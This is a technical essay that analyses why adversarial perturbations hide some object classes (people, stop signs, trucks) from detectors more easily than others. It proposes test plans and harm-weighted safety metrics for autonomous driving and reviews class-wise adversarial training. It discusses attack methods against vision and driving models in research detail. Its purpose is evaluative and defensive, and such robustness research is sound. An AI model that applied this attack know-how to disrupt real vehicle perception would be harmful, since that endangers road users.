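In Tian and colleagues' tests, the gap between the most and least robust classes reached 40 to 50 points on four image datasets and 80 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, cars were the hardest class to disrupt and cats the easiest in all 20 combinations of four adversarial training methods and five attacks. Because the weakness persisted across so many methods, it probably comes from the images.

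Ordinary networks also have accuracy gaps between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared how far each class's accuracy lay above or below the network's average. These profiles were very similar across architectures, with a cosine similarity above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean the same profile. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made almost no difference. Most of these comparisons used clean images, so they show that some classes are consistently hard to recognise, which isn't quite the same as being easy to attack.

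Benz and colleagues conjecture that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. Cats and dogs, for example, were often mistaken for each other. Tian and colleagues found that a network under attack also confused similar classes with each other, but almost never labelled a dog as a truck.

This explanation seems to fit detectors less well, because an object that vanishes becomes background, not a similar class. Resemblance could still explain why trucks ranked below traffic lights in all four rankings despite having more training images. Teli and Oh's objective doesn't distinguish a hidden truck from one labelled "car" or "bus", and both would lower the score for trucks. Resemblance would not explain a low rank for stop signs, which have few lookalikes among COCO's classes.

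To test this, an evaluator could check the labels on the boxes that still cover the lost trucks. If few are "car" or "bus", resemblance isn't the reason trucks ranked low. The evaluator could also add a background term to the objective, so that relabelling no longer satisfies it, and check whether trucks rise in the ranking.

An object's surroundings may also affect how easy it is to hide. Tian and colleagues found that changing the image's background made the most vulnerable class more robust. Stop signs usually stand against sky or trees, while people often stand near other people. Pasting the same stop signs into street scenes where the detector found people would show whether the setting contributes to the gap between the two classes.

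### Object size

A large object usually covers more pixels, shows more detail and produces more overlapping candidate boxes, so a hiding pattern has more to suppress. However, a full-image pattern can also change more pixels on a large object, so a larger object isn't necessarily harder to hide.

The only direct evidence on full-image perturbations is weak. Chen and colleagues attacked SSD on PASCAL VOC with image-specific perturbations at a budget of 8. They remark that their attacks failed on a few classes, such as bicycles and cars, which mostly appear as large objects. They attribute the failures to SSD's limitations with large objects.

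The results by class give little support to the idea that large objects are harder to hide. Cars kept an AP of 0.092 under the class-balanced attack, and bicycles kept 0.092 under the version that weights objects equally. Buses, trains and sofas, which also tend to be large, kept at most 0.011 under the same two attacks. Potted plants kept 0.091 under the object-weighted attack, although they don't usually fill the frame.

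These three values are close to 1/11, or 0.091. The older VOC calculation averages the best precision reached at or beyond each of 11 recall levels. If the most confident detection in a class is correct, the lowest level scores 1 and adds 1/11 to the average, even if the detector finds almost nothing else. Chen and colleagues don't specify their calculation, but if they used this one, a single correct detection per class could explain all three apparent failures.

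By contrast, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) found in *Fool the Stoplight* that when an image contained several traffic lights, their attack worked better on the larger ones. They placed a universal patch under each light to make YOLO detectors mistake red for green. The larger lights were easier to attack because they scaled each patch to two or three times the width of its light, so larger lights had larger patches.

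The average light is 11 pixels wide in the BSTLD dataset and 35 pixels wide in LISA. A square patch twice as wide as the light has 484 pixels in BSTLD and 4,900 in LISA. The patch for the larger light therefore has about ten times as many adversarial pixels, and it loses less detail when it is shrunk to fit. Size also mattered for printed patches. A patch 45 cm wide failed to suppress detections of red lights as the camera moved away, while patches 60 and 75 cm wide worked about equally well at every distance tested.

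Even for these patches, larger traffic lights weren't always easier to attack. BSTLD, which has the smallest lights of the four datasets, was the easiest to attack, which Pavlitska and colleagues attribute to its small number of classes.

The details of a full-image pattern stay the same size in pixels whether they fall on a distant stop sign or a nearby truck, and the perturbation budget stays the same too. Details that disrupt the outline of a small sign may be too fine to affect a truck that fills the frame, or the pattern may suit large objects better. We therefore can't use the result for traffic lights to predict which object sizes a full-image pattern will hide.

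Differences in object size can make one class easier to hide than another, even if class has no effect. Suppose a detector under attack still detects 60% of large objects and 20% of small ones, whatever their class. If 70% of people and 30% of stop signs are large, it detects 48% of people and 32% of stop signs. Comparing people and stop signs of the same size would remove this gap.

An evaluator can check whether object size explains the gap between classes by grouping the objects by box area and calculating retention for each class in each group. A gap that persists within the groups has another cause. A stricter test is to shrink the same photographs to several sizes before adding the perturbation. This changes the size of each object but not its class or pose. The evaluator must turn off any automatic resizing by the detector because it could undo the change.

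### Distance from the confidence threshold

How hard an object is to hide depends on how far its confidence score is above the detection threshold and how quickly that score drops when the image changes, which varies widely between objects. With a threshold of 0.7, an object scored 0.95 should be harder to hide than one scored 0.72 if both scores are equally sensitive to changes in the image. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) uses both factors to estimate how much an image must change before the detector misses a person it had detected.

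For a person with confidence *s* and a detection threshold τ, they define the margin as

*g* = log *s* − log τ

The margin is positive as long as the detector reports the person. They also calculate *b*, the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the margin falls when the image changes in the most damaging direction. The first-order distance to the threshold is

*d* = *g* / *b*

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A person with a confidence of 0.9 has a margin of 0.59, and if *b* is 0.5, the distance is 1.18. Another person has a confidence of only 0.6 and a margin of 0.18, but *b* is 0.1, so the distance is 1.82. The second person is harder to hide despite the lower confidence.

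This calculation assumes that the margin falls in a straight line. Xu and colleagues add a correction for curvature, κ, which measures how the slope changes along the way:

*d*₂ = 2*g* / (*b* + √(*b*² − 2κ*g*))

When κ is zero, this gives the first-order distance. If κ is 0.1 for the first person, the fall in confidence slows and the distance grows from 1.18 to 1.36.

Xu and colleagues tested the corrected score on pedestrians in two datasets, BDD100K and EventPed, using a version of YOLOv8 fine-tuned on each. EventPed contains about 9,000 pairs of images from ordinary cameras and event cameras, including night scenes and partly hidden pedestrians. For every image, they calculated the score, ran an image-specific attack for up to 500 steps, and recorded when the first person disappeared. They did this with two attacks, PGD and TOG.

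The rank correlation between the score and the number of steps was 0.975 for PGD and 0.607 for TOG on BDD100K. On EventPed, the paper's text gives 0.922 for PGD and 0.701 for TOG, but one of its tables gives 0.929 and 0.735. The correlation for PGD stayed between 0.88 and 0.98 when images with one, two and three people were analyzed separately, so the number of people doesn't explain the correlation. The paper doesn't report a correlation for the first-order distance alone, so it's impossible to tell how much the curvature correction adds.

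The very high correlations with PGD may be less surprising because PGD follows the gradient in small steps of a fixed size, so the number of steps is almost a second measurement of the distance. The correlations with TOG, which lowers a different objective, probably better indicate how well the score would predict the success of other attacks. Many images were difficult for both attacks. On BDD100K, 71% of the hardest fifth under PGD was also in the hardest fifth under TOG, compared with 20% expected by chance.

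This evidence only compares images of people with each other. It supports the idea that distance from the threshold affects whether a detection survives, but it doesn't show that people are on average farther from the threshold than stop signs. This attack also succeeds as soon as one person disappears, which makes crowded images easier to attack. Crowded images are harder under Teli and Oh's image-level score because every person has to disappear.

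A universal perturbation adds a further complication, because it can't follow each object's own gradient. If **v** is the pattern and θ is the angle between it and the direction that lowers the object's margin fastest, the first-order estimate of the new margin is

*g*_new ≈ *g* − *b* ‖**v**‖ cos θ

The object disappears when ‖**v**‖ cos θ exceeds *d*. A full-image pattern with a Euclidean length of 35 would hide the first person in the example if cos θ were above 0.034, and the second if it were above 0.052. In an image with 800,000 pixel values, a random pattern typically has a cosine of about 0.001, so it would have far less effect than a computed pattern of the same length. A straight-line estimate is unreliable over such a long distance, but it shows that an object can still be detected either because it is far from the threshold or because the pattern points in the wrong direction to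 hide it.

One pattern can work on many images because the images' damaging directions overlap. Gupta and colleagues collected image-specific perturbations for a network that reads handwritten digits and found that a few directions accounted for most of them. Random combinations of the five most important directions changed 36% of the network's predictions. If the damaging directions for stop signs overlap more than those for people, one pattern could hide stop signs more easily even if both classes were equally far from the threshold.

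An evaluator could measure *d* and cos θ for every object in a detector test and compare the class averages. If people and stop signs with similar *d* still differ in retention, the margin explanation is incomplete. If they also have similar cos θ, the first-order explanation must be wrong.

### Features in the pattern

A universal perturbation can resemble a picture of something. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) shows patterns computed to make classifiers output "sea lion", in which a person can make out something like a sea lion. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) explains this by comparing a classifier's output for the combined image with its outputs for the image and the pattern alone. With a universal perturbation, the output mostly followed the pattern, and the photograph acted like noise. An image-specific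 perturbation had no object-like features of its own and worked only in combination with its image.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found two further differences between universal and image-specific perturbations. Universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class had "semantic locality", meaning small regions of the pattern carried recognisable features, and "spatial invariance", meaning the pattern still worked after being shifted. Image-specific perturbations lacked both properties. The results on resemblance, size and margin mostly come from image-specific attacks, so they may not apply to universal ones.

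If the pattern contains features of a particular class, it should affect some classes more than others. The 2021 study by Benz and colleagues found such differences both in the exception for "bird" under the shared perturbation and on CIFAR-100, where many classes kept a high accuracy while accuracy on the rest collapsed. To hide objects from a detector, the pattern would need features that make them look like background, and it is unclear what those features would be. They might resemble foliage or road surface, in which case objects that usually appear in front of trees or on roads could react differently from other objects.

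Some classes are also hard to attack with patterns computed specifically for them. On the classifier VGG-16, Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet patterns changed 46% of predictions on average, but less than 20% in 77 of the 1,000 classes and more than 80% in 37. If all classes were equally vulnerable, chance would put almost none below 20%, given about 50 test images per class. The attack's success rate on a class differed by only 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so the same classes tended to be hard to attack on both.

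Gupta and colleagues conclude that some classes are inherently harder to disrupt. However, they calculate their patterns from a linear approximation of the network, and some classes may have resisted only because the approximation is poor for them. A related attack that used each image's own gradient changed 96% of predictions, so the approximation made the attack much weaker. When Benz and colleagues optimised class-specific patterns on CIFAR-10, no class kept an accuracy much above 10%.

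The evaluator can compute several shared perturbations from different images and random starting points to find out whether the gap comes from one pattern's features or from the classes. If the class that is hardest to hide changes with each pattern, the features of the individual patterns are probably responsible. If people are the hardest to hide under every pattern, the cause is more likely to be the detector or the data. Adding a pattern to a plain grey image would also show whether the detector finds a class in the pattern alone.

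### A test plan

The first step is to compare similar objects. For every stop sign the detector finds in a clean image, the evaluator looks for a person with nearly the same box area and a confidence score within about 0.02. The person's image must also contain the same number of objects of the target class, to control for crowding.

If the detector is more confident about people because they appear often in its training data, and this confidence protects them, matching on confidence will remove part of the effect of frequency. It is therefore better to match in stages. Suppose the gap in retention is 30 points for all objects, 18 after matching on size and crowding, and 5 after matching on confidence as well. Size and crowding would then account for 12 points, and another 13 would be connected with confidence, whatever its source. The remaining 5 would be unexplained.

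Matching also limits the conclusion to objects that have a counterpart. If most people in the test set appear in groups and most stop signs stand alone, the matched people will be unusual. The evaluator should report how many objects had a match and how the unmatched objects differ from the matched ones.

Next, the evaluator replaces the perturbation with random noise as a control, raising or lowering each pixel value at random by the full budget. If the perturbation doesn't use the full budget everywhere, shuffling its pixels is a fairer control, because this keeps the size of every change and destroys only the arrangement. Suppose noise hides 3% of people and 9% of stop signs, while the perturbation hides 40% and 70%. The gap between the two classes is 6 points under noise and 30 under the perturbation, so most of the 30-point gap depends on the perturbation's structure.

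Noise alone can affect some classes more than others. In Benz and colleagues' 2020 study, Gaussian noise reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 41.6%, but one class (apparently "frog") kept a much higher accuracy than the others. The network had started to label many other images as that class. An evaluator testing a detector under noise should therefore count added false detections as well as lost objects.

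Retraining the detector on fewer images of people is the most informative test, but it also takes the most compute. Keeping a random 1,734 of the 64,115 images with people would match the number of stop-sign images. But deleting the other 62,381 would remove more than half of COCO's training set, along with many of its cars and traffic lights. The evaluator should therefore train a second detector on a random sample of COCO the same size as the reduced set, to separate the effect of fewer people from the effect of less data.

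If the labels for people are deleted but the images are kept, the training software must ignore the regions with unlabelled people or cover them up. Otherwise the detector would learn that unlabelled people are background, which would make them easy to hide for a reason other than the one being tested.

Matching the number of images also leaves the number of objects unequal. At four people per image, 1,734 images would contain about 6,900 people, compared with fewer than 2,000 stop signs. Another run with about 500 images of people would bring the two counts close.

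After retraining, the evaluator computes new perturbations for each detector and compares retention again. Frequency is a major cause of the gap if retention for people falls to about the level of stop signs, but not if it stays well above that level. A detector trained on fewer images of people will probably also be less confident about them, and repeating the matched comparison would show whether lower confidence explains the drop in retention. The evaluator needs to train each version several times with different random seeds, because two detectors trained on the same data may differ in how well they retain each class.

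## Using class results to judge driving safety

Two detectors can keep the same share of objects under attack and still put different people at risk. The retentions and harm weights in this table are invented:

| Class | Retention, detector A | Retention, detector B | Harm weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Traffic light | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
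| Stop sign | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Weighted average | 0.53 | 0.47 | |

Under attack, A misses one in five of the people it found in the clean images, while B misses four in five. The average doesn't show this difference, and neither does the lowest class score (0.2 for both), the range (0.6 for both) or the standard deviation (also equal), because none of these measures depends on which class has which score.

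The weighted average multiplies each retention by the weight for its class and divides the total by the sum of the weights. For A this gives 8/15, or 0.53, and for B 7/15, or 0.47, so A looks safer. But if the weight for stop signs rises from 3 to 5, the same as for people, A scores 0.49 and B 0.51. With these retentions, A comes out ahead only if

3*w*_person + *w*_car > 3*w*_stop sign + *w*_traffic light

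The weight for trucks doesn't affect which detector ranks higher, since both retain half of the trucks. If the other weights stay the same, the ranking reverses once the weight for stop signs exceeds 4.67.

### What a harm weight has to include

If the score is meant to reflect expected harm, the weight for class *c* needs three factors:

*w*_c = *n*_c × *p*_c × *h*_c

Here *n*_c is the number of objects of class *c* that the car meets over some distance, *p*_c is the probability that missing one leads to a crash, and *h*_c is the average harm of such a crash. Suppose the car meets 5,000 people over that distance, one miss in 10,000 leads to a crash, and the average harm is 10 on some scale. The weight for people is then 5. If the car meets 100 stop signs, one miss in 200 leads to a crash, and the average harm is 6, then the weight for stop signs is 3. If one missed stop sign in 100 led to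 a crash instead, that weight would double to 6, which is enough to make B the safer detector.

A company that claims its car is safe would have to justify these weights, because they depend on how fast the car drives, where it drives and what other sensors it has. Someone who tests a detector on COCO photographs knows none of this, but can still publish the retention of every class and say which weights would change the conclusion. Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the results, because in a case like this one the weights can determine the winner.

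### Whether people need more protection than stop signs

Teli and Oh argue that a detector should resist attacks on people better than attacks on stop signs, because crashing into a person is far worse than crashing into a sign. Their results are reassuring by this standard because people ranked as the most resistant class, although the rank of stop signs is uncertain.

*Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (Brown, Berrio Perez and colleagues, 2025) puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year worldwide, with more than half among pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others without a vehicle around them.

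The part about stop signs compares the wrong crashes, because a car that misses a stop sign usually enters the junction without stopping, where it may hit a person or another car. It should compare the harm of hitting a person with the harm of a junction crash.

In the two-detector example, which detector is better depends on the situation. The following probabilities assume that one shared perturbation caused all the losses and that objects disappear independently. At a junction with a stop sign and a person crossing, the probability that the detector misses both is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for B. If a car is crossing instead, the probability is 0.32 for A and 0.12 for B, so B is better. If a person steps into the road where there is no sign, the probability of missing them is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so A is better. The tie in the first case is only approximate in practice,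 because a car that missed the sign arrives faster and may detect the person too late to stop.

Other parts of the car may also compensate for an object the camera misses, and which parts can help depends on the object's class. A car could use a map of stop signs to stop at one its camera missed, unless the sign is new or temporary. A map can't show where a pedestrian will be, but a laser scanner or thermal camera may detect a person the ordinary camera missed. A perturbation added only to the ordinary camera's image doesn't affect those sensors.

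Brown and colleagues' system for road junctions runs one detector on ordinary images and another on thermal images, then combines their confidences, giving more weight to the more confident detector. Thermal cameras show warm bodies well in the dark. But when the researchers merged their training datasets, they put traffic signs and traffic lights in a "don't care" class, so as a backup, the system could help detect people but not stop signs.

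Whether adding a thermal camera would help under attack depends on how the system combines the two cameras' scores. Suppose a perturbation lowers the ordinary camera's confidence in a person to 0.1 while the thermal confidence stays at 0.8. A plain average gives 0.45, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 misses the person. If each score is weighted in proportion to its own value, the combined score is (0.1² + 0.8²)/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.72, and the system still reports the person. Brown and colleagues did not test any attacks, and in other experiments infrared patches hid pedestrians from thermal detectors.

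### Why class is only a rough guide to danger

Ordinary detection scores give the same weight to a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* to argue for measuring how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error.

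For a missed object that is standing still in the car's path, their equations reduce to

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *v t*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking needed to stop just in time. Kaul and colleagues set the reaction time to 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs to brake at 2.1 m/s² for a person 50 metres ahead and at 6.1 m/s² for a person 20 metres ahead. Their limit for emergency braking is 10 m/s². Both people belong to the same class, and missing either lowers retention by the same amount.

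An error's score is the hardest braking the car would have needed while the detector missed the object. In one recording from the Argoverse 2 dataset, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing down. However, a car that hasn't detected the vehicle ahead may not brake at all.

False detections cause a different problem, which Kaul and colleagues measure as the speed a car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. In a recording from nuScenes, a nonexistent object was detected ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have been mild at every moment but would have slowed the car by a total of 26 km/h.

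Across the two datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. No attack caused these errors, so the share could differ under a universal perturbation. Kaul and colleagues also warn that their metrics can't replace tests in which the car reacts to its own errors. Still, if most misses are harmless, a gap in retention between classes may consist largely of objects that the car could safely ignore.

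An evaluator could check this by calculating retention separately for critical objects. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 people in the clean images, 100 of them in the car's way, and still finds 800 of the 1,000 under attack. Overall retention is 0.8, but if those 800 include only 50 of the 100 people in the car's way, retention for critical people is 0.5. This estimate is less precise because critical objects are rare. If the 100 people are independent samples, its margin of error is about ten percentage points.

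The harm of a crash also varies within a class. An early safety metric for detectors, presented in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), accounts for an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. A later metric from the same group, presented in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), multiplies an object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision. The researchers compare this to how engineers set Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which also combine severity and probability.

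For pedestrians, severity comes from a model fitted to real accidents. The probability that a pedestrian of age *A* is killed or seriously injured by a car travelling at speed *V* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013*V*² − 0.0286*A*))

With speed in km/h, this gives a probability of 80% for a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h and 34% at 30 km/h. Gamerdinger and colleagues convert these probabilities to severity scores of about 0.64 and 0.27, so the lower speed cuts severity by more than half even though the object class is the same. For vehicles, they use a different accident model, based on relative speed and the direction of impact.

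These weights have a firmer basis than the 5, 2, 2, 3 and 3 in the invented example, but they still depend on judgements. Gamerdinger and colleagues treat a collision as harmless to the pedestrian if the probability of death or serious injury is below 50%, which is strange when that probability could be one in three. Their final score also gives the worst object 16 times the weight of each remaining object, and the second worst four times. A different choice could change which of two detectors looks safer.

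None of these metrics can settle the disagreement about stop signs. They measure the danger of colliding with the object the detector missed, but the danger of missing a sign or traffic light comes from other road users. An evaluator would also need to account for the traffic at the junction and the distance at which the car first recognizes the sign. The braking formula could still help assess that distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects the stop line from 20 metres away must brake at 6.1 m/s², the same rate as for a person standing there.

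### Predicting which objects matter

Criticality, the need to detect an object to avoid a dangerous situation, is difficult to measure. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) note in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* that it has no standard definition. Their example of an object that doesn't matter is a vehicle behind the car that is driving in the opposite direction. The two are moving apart, so missing it can't lead directly to a collision. Other vehicles behind the car can be dangerous, and the 2025 metric includes a separate score for those that might run into it.

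Most criticality metrics were made for vehicles, which, unlike pedestrians, can't turn on the spot. For pedestrians, Gamerdinger and colleagues draw the area that a person could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, shifted slightly forwards because turning around takes time. A pedestrian is critical if this area overlaps with the area the car could reach, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

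They tested the metric on DeepAccident, a simulated dataset whose crashes follow real accident reports from the United States. They used 480 scenarios, each recorded from four vehicles, with about 5.5 million labelled objects in 161,744 frames. The results for pedestrians include four of the seven metrics they compared:

| Metric | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
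| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| New pedestrian metric | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Precision and recall here describe how well each metric picks out the critical pedestrians, and F1 combines the two. Time to collision almost never raises a false alarm but overlooks 97% of the critical pedestrians. Time to accident has the opposite problem. The new metric has a clearly better F1 than RSS, the best of the earlier ones. (Its precision and recall actually imply an F1 of 0.61, so the published 0.57 may be an error or an average calculated in another way.)

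A recall of 0.45 is still low for filtering out harmless misses, because an evaluator who used the metric this way would also discard more than half of the dangerous ones. The metric's high precision makes it more useful for picking out some misses that almost certainly matter.

The "critical" labels came from rules rather than observed crashes, so F1 measures agreement with those rules. One rule combines three existing metrics, including time to collision and RSS, and the other checks whether an object could reach the car's path. The second rule is similar to the new pedestrian metric, which could favour that metric. As printed, the first rule labels an object critical only if all three metrics do, in which case time to collision would have perfect recall. Its recall is 0.03, so the labels behind the table must come from something other than the printed rule.

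Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained models to predict criticality from 12 inputs: the object's class, its position and size in three dimensions, its orientation, its relative speed in two directions and two indicators of its visibility. The best model, a random forest, reached an F1 of 0.94 over all classes, compared with 0.35 for RSS. The abstract gives 0.96 and an improvement of 275%, but the table implies about 164%. The researchers also picked the decision threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data, so the result is somewhat optimistic. They did not test how well class alone predicts criticality, which would be a direct way to find out how much of the danger a class ranking reflects.

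### From missed objects to lost tracks

A driving system usually tracks objects across frames rather than acting on a single frame. Its tracker predicts where each object will be and matches new detections to those predictions, so it can keep following a car that the detector briefly misses. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at the detector fooled the tracker at most 25% of the time when they covered three consecutive frames. An attack designed for the tracker succeeded nearly every time.

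This protection may be weaker against a universal perturbation, which can cover every frame. Suppose retention is 0.5 and the tracker drops an object after three missed frames in a row. The tracker keeps every object if the detector misses each one in every second frame, but loses half of them if the detector misses the same half in every frame. The second pattern seems more likely when the perturbation stays the same and neighbouring frames look alike, although different parts of the perturbation cover an object as it moves across the image. For video, the evaluator should therefore report how long objects of each class go undetected, as well as the class's retention.

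Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested a universal perturbation on complete tracking systems. They combined two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, with four trackers, SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT, and ran them on seven maps in the CARLA driving simulator. They computed the perturbation on Map 02, with a budget of 8. They chose this map because its perturbation worked best across all the maps, so the attack probably looks a little stronger than one computed on a map chosen at random.

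The perturbation lowered tracking accuracy with both detectors. Wu, Chan and colleagues call the losses substantial, but they show the sizes only in graphs and don't break the losses down by class.

This attack was designed to create false detections by shrinking candidate boxes and raising their confidence. Changing the detector from YOLOv3 to YOLOv4 changed the false objects from mostly birds to mostly chairs. A driving system that mainly tracks vehicles often filters out such classes, so thousands of false birds may do less harm than a few false cars.

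If the perturbation makes the detector label a real car as a bird, the filter removes the car too. An attacker can also target a class that the system won't ignore, as Wu, Chan and colleagues suggest. Such an attack is possible on a detector, since the universal patterns made Faster R-CNN report nonexistent people, though at twice this budget. It is unclear whether those false people would stay in place long enough for a tracker to follow them.

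Wu, Chan and colleagues give exact losses in the text only for image-specific perturbations, which they updated at every frame. One of their scores, HOTA, combines how well a system detects objects with how consistently it tracks them. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56%, depending on the tracker, to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%.

Another score, MOTA, fell to −773% in the worst case. It is calculated as

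MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / true objects

A value of −773% means about 8.7 errors for every true object. At most one of these can be a miss, so at least 7.7 must be false detections or identity switches. The value is therefore almost no help in judging how many real cars the system stopped following. A study of class differences would need to apply the system's usual filter first, then count lost tracks and false tracks separately for each remaining class.

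### Driving models that don't output classes

Some driving systems use an end-to-end model, which takes camera images and directly outputs steering and acceleration. It produces no boxes or class labels from which to calculate retention. Instead of comparing classes, an evaluator has to compare driving situations, such as those where the model has to stop for a pedestrian or a red light.

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models using 14 short recordings, seven from CARLA and seven from real roads. They computed one perturbation for all the images in a recording and tried to make the model steer right and accelerate. They call a pattern "universal" if it works across most images of one driving scene, so it need not work on other roads. Their perturbation budget was 2 for the simulated recordings and 5 for the real ones.

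On the simulated recordings, the perturbations changed the outputs of two models, CILRS and CILR, by these average amounts:

| Situation | CILRS, steering | CILRS, speed | CILR, steering | CILR, speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopping for a pedestrian | 39.9° | 22.9 km/h | 30.1° | 13.3 km/h |
| Stopping for a red light | 41.9° | 26.3 km/h | 43.4° | 26.3 km/h |
| Stopping for or following a car (mean of five recordings) | 24.5° | 21.4 km/h | 21.1° | 19.5 km/h |

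The red-light recording had the largest speed error of the seven recordings on both models. The pedestrian recording had the third largest on CILRS and the smallest on CILR, even though the two models are closely related. There is only one recording of each, so these results don't establish that red lights are the weak point. The pedestrian recording has 18 images taken at a clear sunset, while the red-light recording has 66 taken at a wet noon, and either difference could affect the result.

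The third model, MotionTransformer, was harder to attack on the real recordings, with average errors of 3.5° and 11.0 km/h. It also uses information about movement between frames, which Zhang, Keung and colleagues did not perturb.

All these errors come from recorded images, so the model's mistakes never changed the images it received next. In a moving car, a steering error would change the view, and the model might then correct the mistake or make it worse. The researchers also tested each perturbation on the same recording they had computed it for, which doesn't show whether it would work on another pedestrian at another junction.

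A better test would run the same simulated junction many times with a pedestrian, a red light, a stopped car or nothing in the way, keeping the weather and starting speed the same. The evaluator would compute the perturbation on other scenes and count how often the car stops in time. Suppose the car stops for 95 of 100 pedestrians without the perturbation and for 57 of those 95 with it, and for 90 of 100 red lights without it and 36 of those 90 with it. The car then still stops for 60% of the pedestrians and 40% of the red lights it stopped for before, and these percentages can be compared in the same way as retention. The runs with nothing in the way would show how often the perturbation makes the car stop for no reason.

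This test would also work for a car with a detector. The evaluator could record which missed objects led to a crash and use those records to estimate *p*_c for each class in the simulated scenes instead of guessing it.

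## Training detectors to narrow the gap between classes

Developers who find that an attack makes a detector miss too many people or stop signs can retrain it. The usual method, adversarial training, has made detectors more robust on average, but there is much less evidence that it makes them more equally robust across classes.

### Searching for damage and updating the model

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. For an image *x*, a model with weights θ and a budget ε, it tries to solve

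min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, *x* + δ) ]

The inner step looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss L, its measure of error. The outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Training repeats both steps on other images, computing new perturbations because the updated model has new weaknesses. Benz and colleagues (2021) note that earlier training on fixed, precomputed universal perturbations made classifiers only slightly more robust.

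The inner step determines which errors the outer step corrects. If the perturbations mostly hide people, the detector mainly learns to find perturbed people. Training against an attack that affects classes more evenly might therefore make the detector's robustness more even across classes.

### Object-wise and class-wise training

Chen and colleagues tested this idea on SSD with a perturbation budget of 8. Their object-wise training searches for a perturbation that raises the total loss over all objects in an image. Class-wise training uses the class-averaged loss, which gives every class in the image equal weight. Each perturbation covers the objects in only one image, so they did not test perturbations that work across many images.

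They also adapted a fast form of adversarial training that updates the detector at every step of the search. According to *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, this needs two gradient computations per iteration, compared with 23 for an earlier method called MTD, and made training about three times as fast. The printed algorithm uses the class-averaged loss only in the search. It updates the detector with the ordinary loss, which gives more weight to classes with more matched boxes, and this may limit how much the training balances the classes.

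On COCO, Chen and colleagues measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on clean images and under their class-wise attack:

| Training | Clean | Class-wise attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.451 | 0.003 |
| MTD (their fast version) | 0.242 | 0.077 |
| Object-wise | 0.211 | 0.074 |
| Class-wise | 0.237 | 0.092 |

Class-wise training performed best under attack but reduced clean mAP by nearly half. About half of its relative advantage over object-wise training already appeared on clean images. The comparison with MTD is more direct because the two detectors have almost the same clean mAP. The class-wise attack resembles the one used in class-wise training, which could favour that method, but the method also came first under two other attacks.

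These averages can't show whether the weak classes improved most, and Chen and colleagues give no COCO results by class. They do for VOC, where they claim that their method improves robustness "effectively and evenly". This table shows AP under the class-wise attack for some of the 20 classes:

| Class | Object-wise training | Class-wise training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car | 0.425 | 0.435 |
| Aeroplane | 0.365 | 0.353 |
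| Person | 0.311 | 0.316 |
| Dog | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| Cat | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| Cow | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 0.203 | 0.199 |
| Standard deviation across all 20 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Class-wise training did not narrow the spread between classes. It made the best class slightly better and the worst class worse, so the range grew from 0.367 to 0.402. Compared with object-wise training, AP was lower in 12 classes, higher in seven and the same in one. Chen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so small differences, such as the drop for cows, may be due to chance.

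Class-wise training evened out the classes a little more than object-wise training did under the other two attacks in the paper's table, but not under the attack designed to affect every class. Under the MTD attack, the standard deviation was 0.115 after object-wise training and 0.102 after class-wise training, and AP for cows rose from 0.054 to 0.089. Under the object-wise attack, the standard deviations were 0.117 and 0.107, respectively.

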